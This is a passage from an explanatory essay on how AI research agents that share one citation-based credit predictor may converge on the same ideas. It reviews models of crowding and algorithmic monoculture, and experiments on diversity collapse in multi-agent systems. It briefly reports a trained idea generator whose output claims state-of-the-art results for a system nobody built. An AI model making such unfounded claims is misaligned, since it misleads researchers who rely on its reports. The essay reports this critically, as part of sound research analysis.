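Crowding spreads scientists out only if it makes the neglected option relatively more attractive. It did so in the ten-scientist example, where the first person to leave the crowded favorite gained by switching. The tournament never has this effect, because as copies of X multiply and each wins less often, the expected reward for proposing Y falls just as fast. Switching from X to Y therefore always lowers the expected reward by half a point.

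GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so it especially discourages a lone Y among seven copies of X unless the Judge prefers Y. If all eight ideas are X, their rewards differ only by chance and give the Thinker no reason to try Y. The ranking also covers only eight ideas for one seed paper, so it could not reflect whether other agents were proposing the same idea elsewhere.

Some features of the system preserve variety. Different seed papers usually lead to different ideas, the program samples the Thinker's words partly at random, and training includes a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. None of these features depends on what other agents have proposed. Tong and colleagues report no measure of how varied the Thinker's ideas are, and in the revision they mention recognizing diverse ideas only as future work.

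Other experiments suggest that the danger is real. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) also used GRPO, but rewarded ideas for improving the results of computer experiments rather than for predicted credit. In one task, training a small language model, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. *REI* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning also concentrated proposals on a few families of methods when the task was to improve recommender systems. Its explanation is that some changes, such as a new formula for measuring error, improve results immediately, while potentially better ones need several rounds of work.

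The way an agent searches can preserve variety in its ideas even when its reward doesn't require it. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an agent that could adjust how creatively it searched. On a measure of how much its ideas varied in their basic paradigm, the agent scored 0.943, compared with 0.792 for a simpler agent trained on the same reward and 0.738 for an untrained model of similar size.

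### Other credit predictors

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that the Judge learns from pairs of papers with unrelated aims. This could teach it to respond to superficial cues, such as a popular topic or how an abstract describes its results. The matched-topic test in Tong and colleagues' revision partly addresses the concern about popular topics, but not the one about wording.

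Kale and colleagues instead used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, the highest being 40 or more. Their predictor identified the correct level 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 and about 20 percent for guessing. They then used it to train an idea generator with the reward

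r = 5 × (predicted level)/4,

where the levels run from 0 to 4. The reward depends only on the goal and the single idea, so a thousand copies of a top-level idea would each earn 5. Unlike the tournament, this scheme at least doesn't push the generator to choose between two different ideas that both reach the top level. It also gives the generator no reason to propose both.

The evidence that these ideas are good is no stronger than the evidence for the Thinker's ideas. By majority vote, three language models judged 51.7 percent of the trained generator's ideas impactful relative to a real paper with the same goal, compared with 30.7 percent before training. But individually, the judges approved between 19.9 and 81.8 percent of the trained generator's ideas. One idea that Kale and colleagues present as a success includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody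 had built the system it describes.

In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a network to predict citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual ranking by five-year citation count was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. They had a language model generate 32 research proposals by combining an influential older paper with a promising new one, and kept the proposal with the highest predicted impact. They did not generate more because quirks of the predictor might then determine which proposal scored highest.

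A language model compared the proposal MIRAI selected with one it hadn't, and preferred MIRAI's choice in 48 percent of trials and the other in 36 percent. The same judge preferred another language model's selections to MIRAI's by 62 to 22 percent. Li and Jacobson point out that language models may favor similar proposals, so this result doesn't show which choice would earn more citations. Here too, a proposal's score doesn't depend on what anyone else has chosen.

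A predictor with more information might detect some crowding. *LLM4Impact* (2026), which forecasts citations over five years, also uses related papers and the citation network around an article. Such a model could learn that a tenth similar paper receives fewer citations than the first, but it would still miss projects that nobody has published yet. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate model of each researcher's taste and penalizes ideas that repeat existing work. The penalty also misses unpublished projects, so a hundred agents could propose the same new idea on the same day without incurring it. The separate models would at least give different researchers' agents different preferences.

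### Whether laboratories use them to choose research

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it chooses its research with a credit predictor. Some could be using one privately, since Li and Jacobson offer their model on a public website and Tong and colleagues have published their code. Laboratories could also be asking a general-purpose language model which idea looks best.

The US National Science Foundation has awarded a grant for language models meant to predict discoveries and help direct funding toward them, according to the University of Chicago's *NSF awards $20 million to build AI models that predict scientific discoveries*. James Evans, who worked on the biomedical studies with Foster and Rzhetsky, leads the project. A funding agency could use such forecasts to find neglected work as well as to support projects predicted to succeed, so the effect on the division of labor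 would depend on how the agency was told to use them.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a partner in the project, has built a set of tests for forecasting research, including its impact. When Ai2 simulated twelve months of AI research, the resulting papers were less diverse and less novel than those human researchers had written. Ai2 traced the problem to the step that generated the papers, not to the choice of teams or of earlier work to build on. Variety can therefore shrink while a model is writing proposals, before a credit predictor ranks them.

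## What the models imply when every agent uses the same credit predictor

A credit predictor that ranks proposals can harm a community of agents because every agent that relies on it makes the same mistakes. Even accurate rankings can do harm if all the agents then choose the same approach. The ten-scientist example can separate the two effects.

### Ten agents and a fallible judge

Suppose ten AI research agents replace the ten scientists. The return functions are the same, with a ceiling of 0.6 for the favorite and 0.3 for the long shot, and at most one approach can succeed. But the agents don't know which approach is the favorite. They all rely on the same credit predictor, which identifies the favorite 70 percent of the time. These figures are invented, like those in the original example, and the results below don't come from the literature.

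If all ten agents use the same credit predictor, their chance of success is 0.570 when it is right and 0.285 when it is wrong, or 0.485 on average. If each agent uses a different but equally accurate predictor, and the predictors err independently, the average chance is 0.685.

| How the agents choose | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|
| All follow one shared judge | 0.485 |
| All follow one shared judge that is never wrong | 0.570 |
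| Each follows its own independent judge | 0.685 |
| All use the shared judge, trust it fully and allow for crowding (8 and 2) | 0.640 |
| All use the shared judge, discount for its errors and allow for crowding (6 and 4) | 0.698 |
| No judge, even split | 0.699 |

On average, seven agents go to the favorite with either a shared judge or independent judges. With a shared judge, all ten go 70 percent of the time and none go otherwise, while with independent judges, usually between five and nine go. When returns diminish, a moderate split yields more than the average of the two extremes. So at any level of accuracy, independent judges do at least as well on average as a shared judge.

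Correlated error explains only part of the loss, since the community's chance of success is 0.570 even when every agent follows a perfect shared judge. Greater accuracy can also lower this chance when agents have independent judges. Raising those judges' accuracy from 70 to 90 percent reduces it from 0.685 to 0.627, because more accurate judges agree more often and the agents ignore crowding.

Suppose the agents share the fallible judge but now seek credit and can see how many others work on each approach. If they treat the judge as infallible, eight work on its pick and two on the other approach. Their chance of success is 0.681 when the judge is right, 0.543 when it is wrong, and 0.640 overall.

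Agents that know the judge's error rate would be less confident in its pick. The pick has a 70 percent chance of having the 0.6 ceiling and a 30 percent chance of having the 0.3 ceiling, so its expected ceiling is 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the other approach. The credit equilibrium then puts six agents on the judge's pick and four on the other approach, which gives an average chance of 0.698. An even split, which requires no judge, does marginally better. The six-four split would be better only if the judge were right more than about 72 percent of the time.

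The loss therefore comes from correlated error, ignoring crowding and overconfidence, and developers could fix each one separately. They could reduce correlated error without giving every agent its own predictor. Two independent predictors, each used by five agents, would raise the chance of success from 0.485 to 0.599, and five predictors with two agents each would raise it to 0.665. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deliberately building in this variety through different training data, prior assumptions and model designs. Two predictors trained on the same citation records would probably share many errors, so adding the second would help less than these figures suggest.

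Allowing for crowding matters most in large communities. Forty agents that all follow the shared judge have a 0.510 chance of success. If they also allow for crowding, their chance is 0.892 even when they trust the judge fully, because 13 of them still choose the approach the judge ranks lower. With these return functions, that is nearly as many agents as the approach can use.

### When agents should follow one judge

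These results depend on how quickly returns diminish. With 0.05 instead of 0.3 in the exponent of the return functions, the tenth agent on an approach still adds about 64 percent as much as the first, and the community does best when everyone works on the favorite. With ten independent judges, each right 70 percent of the time, the chance of success is then 0.217. A shared judge that everyone follows does better if it is right more than about 84 percent of the time. Independent judges that were also right 84 percent of the time would do slightly better still, at 0.228, but they might not exist, because a developer can pool far more data to train one predictor than to train ten separate ones.

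If an approach needs a critical mass of agents, concentrating them on one approach can be best even when the shared judge is no more accurate than the independent judges. Suppose that either approach reaches its maximum chance of success with eight agents and has no chance with fewer. The overall chance of success is then 0.51 with the shared judge and 0.23 with independent judges, because independent judges often leave both approaches with fewer than eight agents. An even split always does this, so its chance of success is zero.

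### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They may then all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can also lower the average quality of decisions in ordinary conditions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative.

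In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm may be better off using the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet together they may hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own rankings.

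The same can happen when laboratories choose projects. In another invented example, two laboratories choose from three projects worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Each can use its own ranking of the projects or a shared one. Rankings follow the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking's probability is divided by φ for each pair of projects it puts in the wrong order. φ is 2 for the laboratories' own rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. The shared ranking puts the best project first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for each private ranking, and each laboratory gains by using it. But when both use it, their two projects are together worth 1.239 on average, compared with 1.241 when both use their own.

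When each laboratory has its own ranking, the one that chooses second may notice a good project that the first overlooked. Laboratories that share a ranking overlook the same projects, and they miss the best one 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent when they use their own rankings. The loss comes entirely from correlated error, not crowding, because the laboratories never choose the same project.

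The loss from sharing a ranking is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another the total falls by about 4 percent. If the shared ranking is much more accurate, every firm gains from it. Sharing is also harmless under some kinds of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place in the ranking with a new random draw from the remaining candidates, a firm does equally well with its rival's ranking or an independent one of the same accuracy. With another kind of error and 15 candidates, it does better with its rival's ranking than with the independent one.

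Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of sources. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If advice can be systematically wrong, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

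That condition may fail for a credit predictor. A predictor trained on published papers could consistently underrate a kind of work that used to fail but that a new instrument has made feasible. The guarantee also compares the firms' choices only with the other advice available to them. If a developer gives all its agents one predictor and no alternative, the agents are already using the best advice available to them, however bad the predictor is.

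### One map for every agent

On Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, a credit predictor would give every agent a map of where the hills probably are. If the map were perfect and each agent went straight to the highest point, they would all go to the hill with a peak of 0.75 and leave the one with a peak of 0.7 unexplored. The lower hill is broader, and by Weisberg and Muldoon's formula it contains about two thirds of the significance on the whole landscape. Thoma found a milder version of this problem when her extractors could see everything and neglected the lower hill.

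In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 scientists who share an AI adviser. They used the NK model, in which each approach consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the adviser could help with ten of them. When a scientist consulted it, the adviser recommended the settings that the most successful scientist was using for those ten choices. In other rounds, scientists copied a successful neighbor or experimented on their own.

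The adviser reduced the variety of approaches by about 25 percent on average. When its ten choices had little to do with the other ten, occasional or moderate use often still led to better approaches than a community without the adviser found. When the two halves depended more on each other, the adviser helped little at best, and frequent use did harm. A setting that worked well for the leading scientist often didn't suit someone whose other ten choices were different, and a scientist who tested it lost a round she could have spent experimenting.

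The adviser could do the most harm in communities of broadly skilled scientists. With it, they progressed faster at first but often finished behind similar communities without one, because everyone settled on the same approach too early.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the adviser recommended the settings of a random member of the most successful tenth of the community. This helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the other, the adviser recommended the single change that would most improve the scientist's own approach. This personalized advice helped in a much wider range of conditions, and light use of it preserved or slightly increased the community's variety.

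Personalized advice may do less for copies of one AI agent than for the simulated scientists, who needed different advice because they started with random approaches. A personalized predictor would have almost no basis for distinguishing agents that start with the same model, instructions and seed paper.

The simulation may also underestimate the harm from a mistaken predictor, because its scientists could immediately tell whether a recommendation improved their approach and ignored it if it didn't. An agent that follows a citation prediction may have to finish the project and wait years to find out whether the prediction was right.

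### The same starting belief

Zollman's four researchers kept testing a new treatment partly because they began with different beliefs about it (0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66), which gave even a fully connected community some variety. Four agents that take their starting belief from one predictor would all begin with the same number. If they also shared all their results, they would always agree, so at any moment either all four or none would be testing the new treatment.

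The average of the four beliefs is 0.4975. If a predictor gave every agent this average, no one would ever test the treatment, even though it is the better one. If the shared belief were anywhere from just over 0.5 to 0.69, all four would test it. With Zollman's figures, they would then have a 38 percent chance of eventually abandoning it, compared with 44 percent for the original four researchers. The chance is lower because four agents test the treatment in the first round rather than two, so they gather more evidence.

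When all the agents share a belief, the outcome therefore depends on which belief it is. If the predictor gave all four agents the same belief, chosen at random from the original ones, they would fail to adopt the better treatment 69 percent of the time. They would never try it in half of the cases, and in the other half they would have a 38 percent chance of giving up on it.

Credit could restore the missing variety, as in the earlier example where Zollman's researchers split a prize. Suppose disappointing results have lowered everyone's belief in the new treatment from 0.51 to 0.32. An agent testing it alone expects 0.32 of the prize, while each of the other three expects 0.23, or 0.16 if it joined the lone tester. No agent switches treatments, even though all four have the same beliefs.

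### Competition among users of one model

Competition can also make people use the same AI model in different ways. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, considers n people who use one model to produce something, such as an advertisement or a picture. If only one person produces output k, that person gets dₖ. If C people produce it, each gets dₖ/s(C), where s grows with C. The objective used to train Scientific Thinker has no crowding term like s(C).

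Users can make the model's choices more or less random, for instance by changing its settings or rewording their requests. But they can't change how it ranks the outputs, so a lower-ranked output can become as likely as a higher-ranked one but never more likely.

In one of Raghavan's examples, two people choose between outputs worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. Without competition, both would always choose the output worth 3, so the total value they produce would be 3.0. With competition, each chooses it 80 percent of the time, and the total averages 3.6. If both choose it with the same probability, the average total is highest at 60 percent, where it reaches 3.8.

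Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. More competitors or a harsher penalty for duplication always make people's choices more varied, but never more varied than would be best for everyone. The total value is always at least half the best possible. When many people compete and duplicates split the value equally, the fraction of people who produce each output approaches that output's share of the total value. Kitcher's credit equilibrium has the same form in large communities.

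Selfish choices match ideal ones if people are rewarded only when nobody else produces the same output. Each person then receives exactly what the group would lose without their contribution, as in Strevens's Marge scheme. A similar rule for research agents would give no reward for an idea that another agent also proposed. But, like the priority rule, it would discourage replication.

Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a given category that begins with a given letter. Six small language models supplied the answers, a seventh checked them, and players could adjust how random their model's answers were. More random settings worked better as the number of players grew, but the equilibrium settings were usually less random than was best for the group. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only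 68 percent, but Phi-3.5 did better against enough competitors because its valid answers were more varied.

A credit predictor's accuracy on pairs of papers may be a poor guide to its value for a large group of agents. A less accurate predictor that ranks different opportunities highly could be more useful to an agent whose competitors all use the leading one. Changing the prompt is a weaker substitute for using a different model. In Raghavan's tests, answers to eleven quite different prompts were similar enough within each model and different enough between models that a computer could sort them correctly by model.

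### Assigning different work to copies

A developer that runs all ten agents could tell six to work on the judge's pick and four on the other approach. Human scientists rarely accept such orders, but copies of a program have no careers to protect and need little retraining. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that AI agents benefit from working in groups at least as much as human researchers do, and at lower cost.

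Central assignment works well in the ten-agent example, even with the fallible judge. A planner that trusts the judge fully and equalizes marginal returns splits the agents six and four, which gives an average chance of success of 0.698. A planner that allows for the judge's errors splits them evenly and gets 0.699. Overconfidence therefore makes little difference to the planner, while overconfident credit-seekers get only 0.640. The planner does better because it considers how much each extra agent adds, which limits how many it sends to the approach it overrates.

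But the planner needs a list of approaches and a reasonably good estimate of their return functions. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, object that nobody can know in advance which questions will prove productive, because the relevant knowledge is scattered. They propose that AI "principal investigators" compete for computing time by submitting proposals. A human issues the calls for proposals and sets the budgets but doesn't assign projects. The investigators include mavericks and followers, in roughly Weisberg and Muldoon's sense, and skeptics who try to refute the community's results.

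This objection is weaker against a planner in charge of identical agents. If they all start with the same training and the same predictor, none of them has information that the planner lacks. Their information diverges only as they work on different projects and keep separate records. A planner could therefore make the first assignments and rely on the agents' own proposals later.

Asaria and colleagues have built such a system, which they say has had about ten thousand researchers. Its investigators submitted around 150 proposals, a few tens of which became projects. The first call was for better ways to train language models and specified no technique, but the community converged on one idea, building a large model from a smaller trained one. This convergence may have been sensible, since one laboratory reported that the method reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing.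 But the laboratories that tested that claim disagree about it, and the papers have had no outside review.

The convergence shows that competing proposals don't guarantee a broad division of labor, even with mavericks in the community. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with a central planner that has the same computing budget, so it isn't clear which would divide the effort better. Three AI judges score every proposal on method, value and boldness, and if they share a source of judgment, every funding decision depends on it. Asaria and colleagues call the panel a minimum and compare a homogeneous one to human reviewers from a single school. Their design includes, as one safeguard, a lottery among proposals close to the funding line when the judges can see a proposer's reputation.

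### Choosing at random

Copies could also divide themselves without a planner by choosing at random, which keeps them from all switching at once. In the ten-agent example, if each agent tossed a fair coin, the community's chance of success would be 0.675, compared with 0.485 if they followed the shared judge. The agents would not need to know anything about either approach to do this.

Randomizing is less effective when the agents choose their probabilities to maximize credit. Even if they knew both return functions exactly, each would choose the favorite about 84 percent of the time, and the community's chance of success would be 0.650. If they all chose it about 63 percent of the time, which is the best common probability, the chance would be 0.690. The best assignment gives 0.710.

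Independent random choices waste more effort when there are many options. If 100 agents each choose one of 100 equally good ideas at random, about 37 ideas get no agent, while assigning agents from a list could cover every idea. Random choice also can't reach ideas outside the set the agents choose from, so agents that choose at random among a predictor's ten highest-ranked ideas will never try the eleventh.

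Copies of a language model already make some of their choices at random, so they can behave quite differently from one another. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran each of two coding agents 20 times on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of statistical methods as human research teams had. Anthropic's Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, compared with about 16 per human team. But the agents and the human teams all had the same question and data, and no credit predictor rewarded the agents for choosing one method over another.

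### Agents that do not seek credit

Developers might avoid the problems of credit by choosing a different reward for their agents, but removing credit isn't enough by itself. An agent that works on the approach most likely to succeed behaves like the truth-seekers in Kitcher's first country, and ten such agents with a shared fallible judge have a 0.485 chance of success.

It would be better to reward each agent for its marginal contribution, as under the Marge scheme. A developer would still need a good estimate of the return functions, but it would at least know how many of its own agents were working on each approach.

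The developer might prefer this reward for selfish reasons. If it owns all ten agents, it wins the prize whichever copy makes the discovery, so it gains nothing by having its agents take credit from one another. With accurate knowledge of both approaches, it would choose the community optimum, which assigns six agents to one approach and four to the other.

Competition between developers brings back some of the crowding. Suppose two companies have five agents each, and every agent on the successful approach is equally likely to win the prize for its company. In equilibrium, seven agents work on the favorite and three on the long shot, which gives a 0.705 chance of success. Ten separately owned agents would split eight and two, which lowers the chance to 0.681. Fewer owners therefore mean less crowding in this example, but if both companies rely on the same predictor, their errors remain correlated.

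## Experiments with groups of AI research agents

No published experiment appears to have given a group of agents the same credit predictor and then measured how they divided their work. But several teams have run copies of a language model in parallel on the same problem. Their results show how similar the copies' choices are and, less clearly, what a group loses from that similarity.

### Nine copies of Claude

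In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine research agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. People may face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. All nine agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6.

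In the main experiment, the strong model had to learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents tried to raise a score called *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

Each term is a model's performance on the task. The student is the strong model after training, the teacher is the weak model, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23.

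Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, where it could invent methods, program them and submit the results for scoring as often as it liked. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. In the team that Wen and colleagues call directed, each agent also received a different starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes these directions as deliberately vague. One agent was to try tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and another was to consider weighting some training examples more than others. The undirected team received no starting directions.

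The directed team reached a score of 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours of work that cost about $18,000. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human score, which would put them a little below 0.69.

To measure the variety of the agents' ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of method. These included self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles of several models. At each step they calculated the *Shannon entropy* of the families in use,

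H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family k. H is zero when every agent is working in the same family. With nine agents it can't exceed 3.17 bits, which would require each agent to be in a different family. If five agents were on self-training and two were on each of two other families, it would be 1.44 bits. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families. The directed team avoided this collapse.

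The measure is coarse, since two agents could try very different kinds of self-training and still count as working in the same family. There was also only one team in each condition. Wen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling individual agents, but agents that read the same forum are not independent. The intervals therefore measure variation among agents within a team, not variation between teams given the same instructions. A single persuasive early post about self-training could have influenced what all nine undirected agents worked on.

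The starting directions were also advice from people who knew the field. If one direction pointed toward an unusually good method, the directed team may have done better because of that advice rather than because its agents were spread out. Giving all nine agents the same direction, and repeating this for each direction, would help separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear why the undirected agents converged. They had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behavior), instructions and forum, and the experiment did not vary these separately. The forum alone can't explain the convergence, because the directed team used it too. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when each had a complete local copy of everyone's findings instead of a tool for searching them, though they say such findings from development were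 not validated at full scale.

None of these agents sought credit. A method's score did not depend on how many agents were using it, so no agent had a reason to leave a crowded family. The undirected team was more like Kitcher's first country, where every chemist used X-rays, than like his country of prize-seekers. Its collapse fits what the models predict for agents that ignore crowding, but it is not evidence of how agents rewarded for credit would have behaved.

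### Taste or diversity

Skeptics of automated research often object that language models lack *research taste*, the ability to predict which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or only diversity. Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that agents running many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have guessed.

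The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail illustrate the argument, with scores of 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. A team that picked one at random and worked only on that would expect a score of about 0.75, while a team that tried all five would reach 0.93. This comparison overstates the benefit of diversity if further work on the chosen method would have improved it. The five are also not a random sample, because Wen and colleagues selected them for being interesting.

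Diversity can replace taste only if testing an idea is quick and takes few resources. Each training run in this study took less than two hours, so an agent could soon abandon a bad idea. An agent that had to wait years for citations could not learn this way and would depend much more on choosing a good idea at the start.

Even a score that is quick to compute may be a poor guide to what people ultimately want. The directed team's best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and fairly well on computer code (0.47). But when the researchers tried one of the team's top methods on a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

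### Similar choices before any communication

Copies of one model can make the same choice without seeing what the others did. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated Mason and Watts's map-searching experiment with 16 language-model agents instead of 16 people. Each agent used a separate copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and had 15 rounds to find high-scoring squares on a 101-by-101 grid. From the second round on, each agent could see what three neighbors had chosen and earned.

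In 480 games with 16 agents each, 7,677 of the 7,680 first choices were the exact center of the grid. The center is a reasonable place for a lone searcher to start, but when 16 agents all start there, they learn the value of one square instead of 16. The agents' instructions described the network and its other members, so they had enough information to see the problem.

He and colleagues then added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first square at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.44 points on a scale of 100, while changing the shape of the network changed it by less than 3 points. Depending on the difficulty of the map, groups with the extra sentence found a square worth at least 99 points in 62 to 76 percent of games, compared with 25 to 54 percent for groups without it.

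He and colleagues also tested agents that used a standard statistical search procedure instead of a language model. The agents all used the same procedure but started at different random squares, and they found a square worth at least 99 points in 91 to 99 percent of games. Like the swarm that Alexander and colleagues simulated, they show that identical searchers can spread out if their circumstances differ.

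The randomized language-model agents did slightly better in networks that spread information quickly, as people had in the original experiment. He et al. found no sign that slow networks helped on harder maps. These results don't count against the Zollman effect, because the agents saw exact payoffs.

Language models also repeat themselves when they generate research ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which only about 5 percent of 4,000 generated ideas, or about 200, were not duplicates. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

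However, Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern while developing their system. Before any agent started work, they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas, which was heavily skewed toward directions such as self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. No agent had yet posted an experimental result for others to copy, so the undirected team's convergence probably began at least partly with preferences built into the model.

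### How discussion affects variety

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents discuss their ideas before writing them down. In each discussion, a small group of agents talked about one of 20 research topics and then produced a single proposal. Most agents ran on the model DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues ran 50 separate discussions on each topic for every arrangement they tested, and collected more than 10,000 proposals in all.

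The main measure of variety was the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many completely different proposals would contain as much variety as the whole set. A set of identical proposals scores 1, whatever its size. Five human experts compared pairs of sets and judged which was more diverse, and the score matched their judgments 87 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues gave the agents different roles. Groups of early-career researchers working as equals scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals, while groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65. Groups led by a senior expert also produced proposals that were similar to one another. But when everyone could speak as an equal, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones, so expertise alone doesn't explain the lack of variety. The problem seems to have been the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

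The more varied proposals weren't clearly better. A language model rated the interdisciplinary groups' proposals 8.50 out of 10 for overall quality and the early-career groups' proposals 7.88, though it rated the latter more workable. Nobody carried out the research, so the ratings don't show which set contained the best idea. The best idea may matter more than the average quality to a funder who can pick one proposal from each set.

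Larger groups added little variety. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. They treat this as a loss of efficiency, but if each discussion ended in one proposal regardless of group size, there is no obvious reason for variety across discussions to grow in proportion to the number of participants.

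A likely explanation for the low scores is that discussion moved each group toward ideas the model already favored, which were the same for every group. The groups had no contact with one another, so they can't have copied each other's ideas. Two changes to the procedure helped. Having agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's gave the discussion more variety at the start, and splitting them into subgroups kept them criticizing one another for longer. A team with a shared forum could easily adopt the first change by having each agent post a plan before it can read the others' posts.

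Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes mainly from how agents interact, not from shortcomings of the models. Some of their other results make this less certain. Proposals from GPT-5.1, a newer model, stayed in one narrow region in every role and arrangement they tried with it. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, splitting the agents into subgroups seemed to reduce variety, although that comparison did not fully control for the agents' roles.

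### Copying a successful colleague

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from watching one another when each is rewarded only for its own work. Ten agents played a bandit game with 25 options for 100 rounds. Before choosing an option, an agent could check what one colleague had chosen and earned in the previous round. Checking and deciding used up part of a fixed allowance of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

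Simple programs that followed a fixed statistical rule earned more when they could see their colleagues' choices, mainly because they found good options sooner. But agents using the three language models tested had no clear advantage when they could watch their colleagues, compared with agents that worked alone and used the same total number of tokens. Over the 100 rounds, agents using GPT-OSS-20B earned 20.7 percent less when they could watch their colleagues. Agents using the other two models earned 1.5 and 4.0 percent more, but these differences could be due to chance.

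The GPT-OSS agents failed because they explored too little as a group, not because they copied bad choices. In 93.2 percent of comparable cases, the option an agent copied had a higher average payoff than the best one it had found by itself, so copying helped the individual agent. But once the agents could see a good option, they converged on it and tried far fewer options as a group, which left fewer discoveries to copy. Zollman described the same problem, in which exploration is a public good.

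Jha and colleagues tried to correct this by making agents explore on their own in 15 percent of rounds. The GPT-OSS groups then tried more options, but they still did no better than solo agents under the same rule. Agents running on the model Qwen3-14B used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to watch that they failed to choose an option in 19 percent of rounds, compared with 2 percent when working alone. Reserving half of each agent's token allowance for the choice largely fixed this, but it did not give the watchers a reliable advantage either.

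In a second experiment, agents in groups of five wrote and revised their own *skill files* (written instructions for doing a task). All the files began as copies of one original. Jha and colleagues traced each agent's final file back to the first revision it descended from. With GPT-OSS-120B, the five files came from an average of 4.83 different first revisions when agents worked alone, but all came from the same first revision when agents could copy one another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the average fell from 5 to 2.33.

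This narrowing did not noticeably reduce the agents' accuracy, and the GPT-OSS groups used about a third fewer tokens for learning. Pursuing fewer lines of work can therefore save tokens when most reasonable starting points lead to similar results. It would be riskier on a problem like Derex and Boyd's remedy game, where the best solution required ingredients from two separate lines.

The timing of copying also mattered. Jha and colleagues gave each agent four chances to look at a colleague's skill file. GLM agents that spread these looks over the whole experiment finished 2.42 percentage points more accurate than those that used them all in the first ten rounds. Waiting made them more likely to find a file that somebody had already improved. Bernstein and colleagues found something similar in people, who did best when they saw their partners' routes only every third round.

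Language models may also copy less selectively than people do. In the map-searching game, agents chose a square close to a neighbor's previous choice 77 percent of the time, or 86 percent if they had started at random, compared with 54 percent for people. Agents that copied more often earned only slightly more, whereas copying was strongly linked to earnings among people. By the last round, the agents were on average only two or three squares apart, while people were still about ten apart.

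### Coding agents that varied their methods

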